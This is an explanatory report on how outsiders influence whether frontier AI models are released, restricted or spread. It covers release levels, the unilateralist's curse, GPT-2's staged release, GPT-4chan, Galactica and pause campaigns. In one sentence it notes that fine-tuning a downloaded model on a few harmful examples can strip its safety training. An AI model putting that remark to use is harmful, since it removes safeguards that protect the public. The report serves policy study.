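# How civil society influences the release, restriction and spread of powerful AI

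## Who decides on a release, and what outsiders can do

A release decision is a choice about who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system and in what form, including whether to delay, limit or withdraw it. Companies make most of these decisions and governments make some. Civil society consists of people and groups outside government and company management: nonprofits, researchers, professional bodies, employees speaking for themselves, users and protesters. Some of them want to keep a system, or the ability to build it, in few hands (containment), while others want to spread either one widely (proliferation).

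The disagreement is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Wide access lets outsiders audit a system and keeps a few companies from holding all the power, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent.

### Levels of release

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter the model, so how much control a company keeps depends mainly on who gets the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A simpler four-level scale covers most disputes.

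At the most closed level, the model stays inside the company. Outsiders may not know it exists, and only the company's staff can study it.

The next level is access for selected partners, such as security firms or university researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted its Mythos model this way out of concern about hacking, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of that decision, argues that an early release to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind, while a public release equips both.

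A controlled service reaches many more people. Customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on computers the company controls. ChatGPT works like this. At the last level, open weights, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. Some developers also publish the training data and code.

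A company that has kept the weights private can undo a release at the first three levels by updating safety filters, revoking access or shutting the system down. Zhang points out that none of these measures works once the weights are public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds no way to roll back all existing copies. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. It adds that training a downloaded model on a small number of harmful examples can remove its safety training.

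Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Withdrawing the model does not undo harm that users have already done, and its weights can leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days. Partners who receive the weights can also pass them on.

One model can move through several levels of access. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened it to API customers, and finally published the weights.

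### Who makes the decision

Company leaders set the initial level of release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Investors seldom choose the level themselves, but leaders need their money. A company can keep investors' support when it restricts releases. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

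Governments can overrule a company's decision to offer a model to partners or customers. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reported that a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers. Governments have less control over open weights. Zhang writes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised limits on publishing weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them.

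Once a model's weights are public, the platforms that host them, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, can also restrict access by removing the model from their sites, but they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues also warn that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when somebody modifies it and uploads the new version.

### Five kinds of action

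Outsiders hold none of these positions, but they can do five things to affect what happens:

- They can persuade the decider. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped a plan to publish a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 after talking with researchers, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.
- They can make a decision costlier. Users can cancel their subscriptions when a company withdraws a model they rely on.
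- They can supply information. METR, a research nonprofit, tracks companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold.
- They can change the law. Nonprofits can lobby for a statute such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks.
- They can build and publish a model themselves. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, developed the language model BLOOM in the open.

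The first four can help people who want a system to spread or people who want to contain it, but building and publishing a model helps only those who want it to spread.

### Why holding back is harder than spreading

Containment requires every developer capable of building a system to hold back, because a single publication is enough for it to spread. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can release, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. This happened on a small scale with GPT-2, when Leahy kept his copy private but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

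Suppose ten developers can each build a certain model, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases it. If a campaign fully persuades one developer to withhold the model, the chance that all ten do so rises only to 0.9⁹, or about 39%. For that chance to reach 90%, each developer would have to be about 99% likely to withhold it.

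Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such failures occur even if everyone wants only the common good. In their model *N* agents can each take some action alone. The action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate equals *V* plus an independent random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. If the action is in fact harmful, so that *V* is negative, a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability

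*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of the *N* agents does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten. The risk grows because the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates tends to be well above the true value. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

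Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or defer to a group decision. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they agreed to temporarily halt research that combined DNA from different sources. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. The same mathematics is also an argument against giving everyone a veto. If an action needs unanimous consent, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group will block too many useful things.

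The largest difference with AI companies is that they watch one another. After OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, Solaiman and colleagues saw similar caution at other laboratories, including the makers of a text generator called GROVER. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not establish that the other laboratories were copying OpenAI. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks and openly asked other companies to do the same, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

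Imitation changes the odds considerably. If all ten developers followed a single leader who was 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten would hold back would also be 90%. If the leader's restraint instead made each of the other nine 98% likely to hold back, the chance would be about 75%. A campaign aimed at one influential company could then achieve much more than it would if each developer decided independently. It could also backfire, since a leader that publishes gives its rivals a reason to follow.

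Companies also have motives besides the common good. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argued that the essay's conclusion does not follow when agents have different values or hidden incentives. A company that sells access to its model has commercial reasons both to get customers soon and to keep its weights private.

The essay raises the objection that lone dissenters have often done good, and Bostrom and colleagues concede much of it. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably disagreed. They answer that past societies may have suppressed independent action too strongly for other reasons, in which case the curse helped offset that suppression. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thought that institutions usually deal with the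 problem. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will catch its dangers. He saw more need for caution with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought future AI fit all three. The problem is also milder for actions that can be reversed, so it is more serious for open weights than for a hosted service.

Restraint that eventually fails may still delay the spread of powerful AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking-related skills that October. Who is held back during those months is central to the dispute over open weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only people without another route to the same capability. Well-funded attackers may steal weights or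 train a copy on a hosted model's answers, while a volunteer who maintains public software may have to wait. Under the baseline rates Commey assumes, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. Withholding delays casual wrongdoers most, because they have few other routes, and either restriction or release can come out better depending on the numbers used.

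### The test of influence

A company may change its plans after a campaign for reasons unrelated to the campaign. To judge how much the campaign mattered, it helps to ask whether the decision changed after it, whether the decision-makers cited it as a reason, whether something else could explain the change, and whether the change lasted.

Larch, an invented company, plans to publish a model's weights on 1 June. Two hundred biologists sign a letter in April asking it to wait until an outside laboratory has tested the model. On 20 May, Larch postpones publication, and its chief executive cites the letter. The laboratory tests the model over the summer, and Larch publishes the weights on 1 September.

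Larch changed its decision after the letter and gave the letter as a reason. That stated reason deserves some suspicion, because a company might rather credit respectable critics than admit a problem of its own. Another company might give way to pressure and deny it. Suppose an internal memo later showed that Larch's engineers had found a serious fault on 10 May and needed until late August to repair it. The delay would then probably have happened without the letter. The use of an outside laboratory would still be evidence of the letter's influence, because the repair did not require one and Larch had never used one before the biologists asked.

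The delay ended after three months, and nobody can now take back the weights. The outside testing will last only if Larch repeats it with its next model. On this evidence, the biologists probably won one round of outside testing, but they can claim little credit for the delay.

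## GPT-2 and the norms of AI researchers, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that had begun as a nonprofit, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. AI researchers usually published their models along with their papers, so the decision started a public argument about whether they should ever withhold one. OpenAI published the full model nine months later. It also wrote a long report on the episode. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, including people on both sides of the dispute.

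### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could write several coherent paragraphs, though users often needed a few tries to get a good result. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a small version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

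OpenAI had motives besides preventing misuse. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled colleagues becoming worried as they played with the model during 2018, but also described the decision as symbolic. OpenAI wanted to change publishing habits before a really dangerous model arrived and before a competitor published something similar. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a related system.

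Before GPT-2, outsiders had helped raise the question of whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings for security reasons. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written largely by Oxford and Cambridge academics and OpenAI staff, discussed the question but left it open.

The February announcement did not promise that OpenAI would release the larger versions. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second size and explained that each step would give people time to study the model before the next. Versions with more parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, generally produced better text. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's report by Solaiman and colleagues.

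| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

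From May, OpenAI also gave four outside groups access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for social biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without its approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds.

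Cornell's results mattered most for the final decision. Its researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported average scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The largest model, which was still withheld, therefore scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, which was already public. That was less than a third of the gain between the two smaller versions. Readers also tended to explain away factual errors if a story seemed plausible.

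The other findings were less comforting. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it then produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and a detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written.

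OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but little sign that they had the skill to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of it to press coverage of the first announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably drawn some of the attention it feared. They acknowledged that the monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public forums.

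In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the largest version. It noted that others had released larger models since August, but presented its own release as the last step in the plan. Cameron later told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### Hype or a useful habit

Many language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative, with critics saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. Packt Hub collected some of the first Twitter responses. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce it. Mark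 Riedl of Georgia Tech thought the work was good, but that withholding the model helped OpenAI by making its results look more impressive, stopping others from checking them and letting the company talk about saving the world.

Test results gave some support to the charge of hype. On one standard test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, GPT-2 scored 17.48 against a previous record of 18.3, where lower is better. One researcher joked that an improvement of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI was concerned about the quality of the text GPT-2 could write, and a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large one in fluency. But it shows why restraint is hard to organise in a field that advances in small steps, where no single paper is obviously the one to hold back. Shevlane adds that a laboratory which calls its model newly dangerous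 is also claiming to have built something new, so its rivals will see the warning as a bid for credit.

Other critics thought that withholding models was bad for safety. Rowan Zellers led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built GROVER, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. He told Shevlane that not releasing such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because defenders needed to study them to prepare. His team did not put its largest version online at first, but gave it to researchers who asked by email. This was an alternative to OpenAI's four partnerships, but it was not very secure, because Zellers checked applicants mainly by searching for their names online.

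The magazine The Gradient published articles for and against OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the decision unnecessary for safety and harmful to progress. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison of GPT-2 with earlier tools such as Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It also said that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

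Much of the disagreement arose because critics and defenders judged the decision by different standards. As far as anyone could observe, the critics were mostly right that GPT-2 would not do serious harm. The defenders cared more about the next ten years. They wanted researchers to get used to pausing before publication while mistakes would still do little harm, and for that purpose it did not matter much whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous. The drawback is that a false alarm can make people less willing to believe the next warning.

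### How long the withholding lasted

OpenAI expected others to reproduce its work and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Most kept their models private. Connor Leahy, the Munich student who dropped his plan to publish, was the best-known case.

Leahy spent about 200 hours on his copy, using free computing power from Google that he valued at roughly $43,000. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind, and asked for counterarguments. In his account, quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, three OpenAI employees then talked with him for an hour about possible misuse. He found them respectful and learned a good deal, but still leaned towards publishing.

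Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, then tried a different argument. He told Leahy that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. He was more concerned that it would make researchers less likely to respect one another's safety concerns when somebody built a truly dangerous system. Leahy changed his mind at once. He had agreed with few of OpenAI's claims about GPT-2, but he did not want to become famous for breaking the norm of respecting such concerns.

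Leahy gave up less than it first appeared, because his copy was much weaker than GPT-2, as he admitted in *Addendum*, a note on his decision. On three standard tests, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already published. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that the model's weakness made it easier for Leahy to give up the release and take credit for restraint. That is possible, but Leahy thought he knew how to fix the model and still stopped working on it.

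In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice and put a 1.5-billion-parameter model online for anyone to download. They had no previous experience with language models and trained it by adapting GROVER's published code. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, estimated the cost of a training run at about $50,000 and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that withholding such a model gave little protection because so many people could build one, and that a public copy would help researchers detect machine-written text. They had written to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and received no useful answer.

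In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text. Salesforce had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, but not with OpenAI's policy staff. GROVER's developers put their largest version online the same month, arguing that the release of other large models had left little reason to withhold it.

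Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. Cost was a weak barrier to copying GPT-2 because Google was paying for much of the computing. Gokaslan told him that Google wanted researchers to publish work made on its specialised chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. Google's staff did, however, ask the Brown students to release their model quietly. NVIDIA published code that made it easier to train large models on its own chips. Persuading every researcher not to copy GPT-2 would not have been enough, because companies that sold computing power also benefited from the copying.

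Still, several laboratories did hold back, and their decisions are better evidence of imitation than OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, wrote in May 2019 that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues, though it thought they exaggerated the danger of fake news. NVIDIA kept the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model private, and Microsoft did the same with a 17-billion-parameter one in 2020. Cameron attributed NVIDIA's choice to fear of bad publicity and Microsoft's to concern about the risks. Shevlane could not interview the people who built those models, so their reasons are less certain.

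Companies could restrain their researchers more easily than universities could. They already reviewed papers before publication and employed lawyers, publicists and policy staff who would notice a risky paper. Companies can also use this power to silence critics. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models, and she left the company in the dispute that followed. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress discussion of the risks.

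### What researchers thought about publication

The most outspoken people in the dispute may not have been typical. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted between 16 September and 13 October 2019, just before OpenAI published the largest GPT-2. The team emailed 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

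In one question, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether institutions should practise "pre-publication review", defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The lead and senior authors would take part in a discussion of at least an hour, which could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. Respondents had to weigh the time this would take researchers, and 59% still agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

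Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, including methods, code, training data and trained models. The options ran from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a general description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest option, compared with 22% for the trained model.

On average, respondents thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models, so the other 78% did not necessarily want to keep models private. This position is compatible both with what OpenAI did and with publishing nearly everything. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

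The survey results cannot show whether the GPT-2 episode changed opinions, because nobody had asked the same questions before February 2019. People who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review, and they may also have been more willing to answer. Compared with people who did not reply, respondents were more often academics and had fewer citations. Each respondent saw only three of the seven parts of research, so at most about 225 people judged each part.

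Some institutions adopted a form of review soon afterwards. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to write about the possible impact of their work on society. Ethics advisers examined some of the submissions, and the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The requirement reached many more researchers than OpenAI's experiment had, but a conference that rejects a paper cannot stop its authors from putting their model online.

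### EleutherAI and the open copies of GPT-3

OpenAI tested the norm much harder with its next model, GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights and gave approved customers access through an API. This time it did not promise to publish the full model after a few months.

In July 2020 Leahy and other volunteers who had met on the chat platform Discord founded EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. They first assembled the Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of training text. In March 2021 they published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and that June members of the group released GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX followed in February 2022, with 20 billion. As with the copies of GPT-2, companies supplied the computing power. Google's research programme supported the earlier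 models, and the cloud company CoreWeave supported GPT-NeoX.

Leahy did not think he had abandoned his concern about safety. He argued in 2021 that wealthy companies and governments could already build such models, while independent safety researchers could not study one unless somebody gave them the weights. He also thought OpenAI had revealed the most important secret by showing that making models larger worked so well. Zellers had made a similar argument about GPT-2. People who worried about dangerous AI disagreed about what caution required, and could reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

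EleutherAI changed who could work with large language models, but its largest model had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Openly published models of GPT-3's class took more than two years to arrive, whereas students had published a copy of GPT-2 after six months. BLOOM, from the BigScience research community, reached GPT-3's size in July 2022. Norms among researchers can hardly explain the longer delay, because EleutherAI had been openly trying to copy GPT-3 since the summer of 2020. The main obstacle was that training a model of that size required far more computing power than volunteers could get.

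### GPT-4chan and Galactica

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, revealed that he had trained EleutherAI's GPT-J further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism and other abuse. He had used bots running the resulting model, which he called GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling readers that a machine wrote them. He had also uploaded the model's weights to Hugging Face, by then the main website for sharing models.

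Researchers objected on the model's page and on social media. One complaint was that no university ethics board would have approved an experiment on forum users who did not know about it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company did not support the experiment and would have tried to discourage it. Within days of Kilcher's video, the company restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

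Later that month Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political theorist there, published an open letter condemning Kilcher's actions. More than 300 researchers and practitioners signed it. They accepted that somebody might have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as to detect it, but they objected to deploying the model on a public forum. They also conceded that the AI community had no shared norms for responsible release, three years after OpenAI had tried to start some.

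Kilcher and his defenders answered that the board was already full of such language and that nobody had shown harm to a particular person. Their answer was reasonable about the size of the damage but less so about consent, and it did not address what others might do with the weights on forums where abuse was less common.

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources. Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research, solving problems and writing encyclopaedia articles, and anyone could try it on a public website. Researchers soon found that it invented papers, attributed them to real scientists and wrote confident articles about nonsense, such as the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, warned that its answers were wrong or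 biased but sounded authoritative.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November. The team thanked users for their feedback and said that it had paused the demo, while the models remained available to researchers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. Anyone could still download the weights of all five model sizes, up to 120 billion parameters, under a licence that forbade commercial use.

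Removing the website but leaving the weights available made some sense. The critics had mostly worried that students and other members of the public would trust false answers, and the website exposed many more of them to that risk than the weights did, because using it took no technical skill. But anyone who wanted to produce fake science in bulk could still do so with the weights. Removing the website also did not keep fluent, unreliable chatbots away from the public for long, as OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks later.

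### What release practice became

Leading companies later became more secretive than OpenAI had been in 2019, and their reasons changed. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, launched in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and methods. VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI’s GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* quotes OpenAI's reasons, which were competition and safety. With GPT-2, OpenAI had withheld the model temporarily and published a long account of its risks. By 2023 secrecy also protected OpenAI's business, so it was harder for outsiders to tell how much of the secrecy served safety.

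Companies still use staged release, but they now usually widen access to one hosted model instead of publishing the weights of increasingly large models. This lets them withdraw access later, which OpenAI could not do after publishing GPT-2's weights. Other developers continued to publish weights, and disputes over that practice from 2024 onwards involved governments as well as researchers.

GPT-2 soon became trivial to reproduce. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of its class at around $20, compared with the Brown students' $50,000. Willison also quotes Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team. Looking back, Clark compared the decision to a financial bet in which an investor is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

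### How much outsiders changed

OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2 before any public campaign, so outsiders deserve little credit for that beyond the academics' part in the 2018 report. They had more effect on its later release decisions. OpenAI cited Cornell's ratings as a reason for publishing the largest version, and a senior employee admitted that the existence of copies had also influenced the decision. However, OpenAI had already said in August that it planned to publish within a few months, so outsiders may have made it more confident about an irreversible step without changing the date by much. Outsiders most clearly influenced Leahy, who reversed his decision after one conversation and explained why. But the copy he withheld was weak, and less than two years later he was helping to publish stronger models.

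Hugging Face changed its decision on GPT-4chan and disabled downloads after researchers complained, and its chief executive publicly shared their disapproval. The complaints also threatened the company's reputation, so their influence is hard to separate from its wish to protect itself. The open letter cannot have caused the block, since it came afterwards. Hugging Face kept downloads disabled, but this did not remove existing copies. The letter may have discouraged similar experiments, though there is no good evidence either way.

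Galactica is the strongest of the three cases. Meta took the demonstration down within three days, referred to users' feedback when it did so, and never brought it back. Meta might have noticed the errors on its own, but it had been confident enough to launch, and nothing else that happened in those three days explains the reversal as well as the criticism does. However, the researchers succeeded only with the website, since Meta left the weights online.

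## Calls to halt frontier AI: letters, protests and polls, 2023 to 2026

The disputes over GPT-2 and Galactica concerned models that already existed. In 2023 campaigners began asking companies not to train the next generation of models. Halting training prevents a model from spreading more reliably than any limit on its release, because nobody can leak, steal or copy a model that does not exist. Companies also lose more from a halt, since they have to give up a product instead of restricting who can use it.

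### The six-month pause

The best-known demand for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

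More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, as Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two men who had helped spread open models: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy, by then head of the AI company Conjecture. The total eventually reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because pranksters added people who had not signed, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

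The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the amount of computing used in training and setting a limit for all companies. The institute also said that companies could keep selling their existing systems.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also distrusted the companies. The letter's first footnote cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who replied that the letter drew attention to imagined future minds and away from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The institute answered that both present and future harms deserved attention. It accepted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost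 any task, but thought the consequences would be profound if it was right.

### What companies and governments did next

No major laboratory announced a pause, and Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the supposed pause had been more like the start of a race. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, unveiled his own AI company in July (Metz and McBride, 2023). In September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

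Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies, which he thought were caught in a race to the bottom. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he described the letter's key goal as making people feel safe to express their fears about AI. The letter had asked for a pause, and he said this after none had happened, so his account is weak evidence of what the organisers originally hoped for.

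Governments were more active. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), by the institute's director, lists three steps they took within a year. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model, and Aguirre wrote that companies had, if anything, sped up.

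It is hard to say how much of this activity the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to AI four months before the letter appeared. The clearest link is in the European Parliament, where a dozen members working on the AI Act published their own open letter in April 2023. They found parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed that AI needed much more political attention, and they asked for a global summit. Britain held one in November, although its government had its own reasons for wanting to host.

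### Longer halts with conditions

Under a six-month pause, training resumes on a fixed date even if no one has solved the problem. Later campaigns instead asked for a halt that would last until developers met certain conditions.

| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
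| September 2026 call | Development, deployment and sale of frontier AI | After five conditions on oversight, disclosure, liability, dangerous capabilities and critical sectors |

The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's former security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

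The statement is one sentence long, which probably helped such a varied group agree on it. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a prohibition would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both points are fair, but nobody has said who would measure the scientific consensus or how much public support is enough. A company could also release every model it had in October 2025 without breaking the proposed rule, because none was superintelligent.

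On 29 September 2026, groups working on free expression, labour, racial justice and the environment issued a call that gave companies much less discretion. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives the text. More than 60 organisations and experts supported it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They wanted governments to immediately stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models and begin negotiating a treaty. They also asked investors to withhold money and press companies to stop.

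The signatories set five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

- Independent assessors must certify a model against international standards before its release, including its containment and shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies must disclose what they spend on safety, as well as serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for executives.
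- Governments must ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
- Governments must put strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

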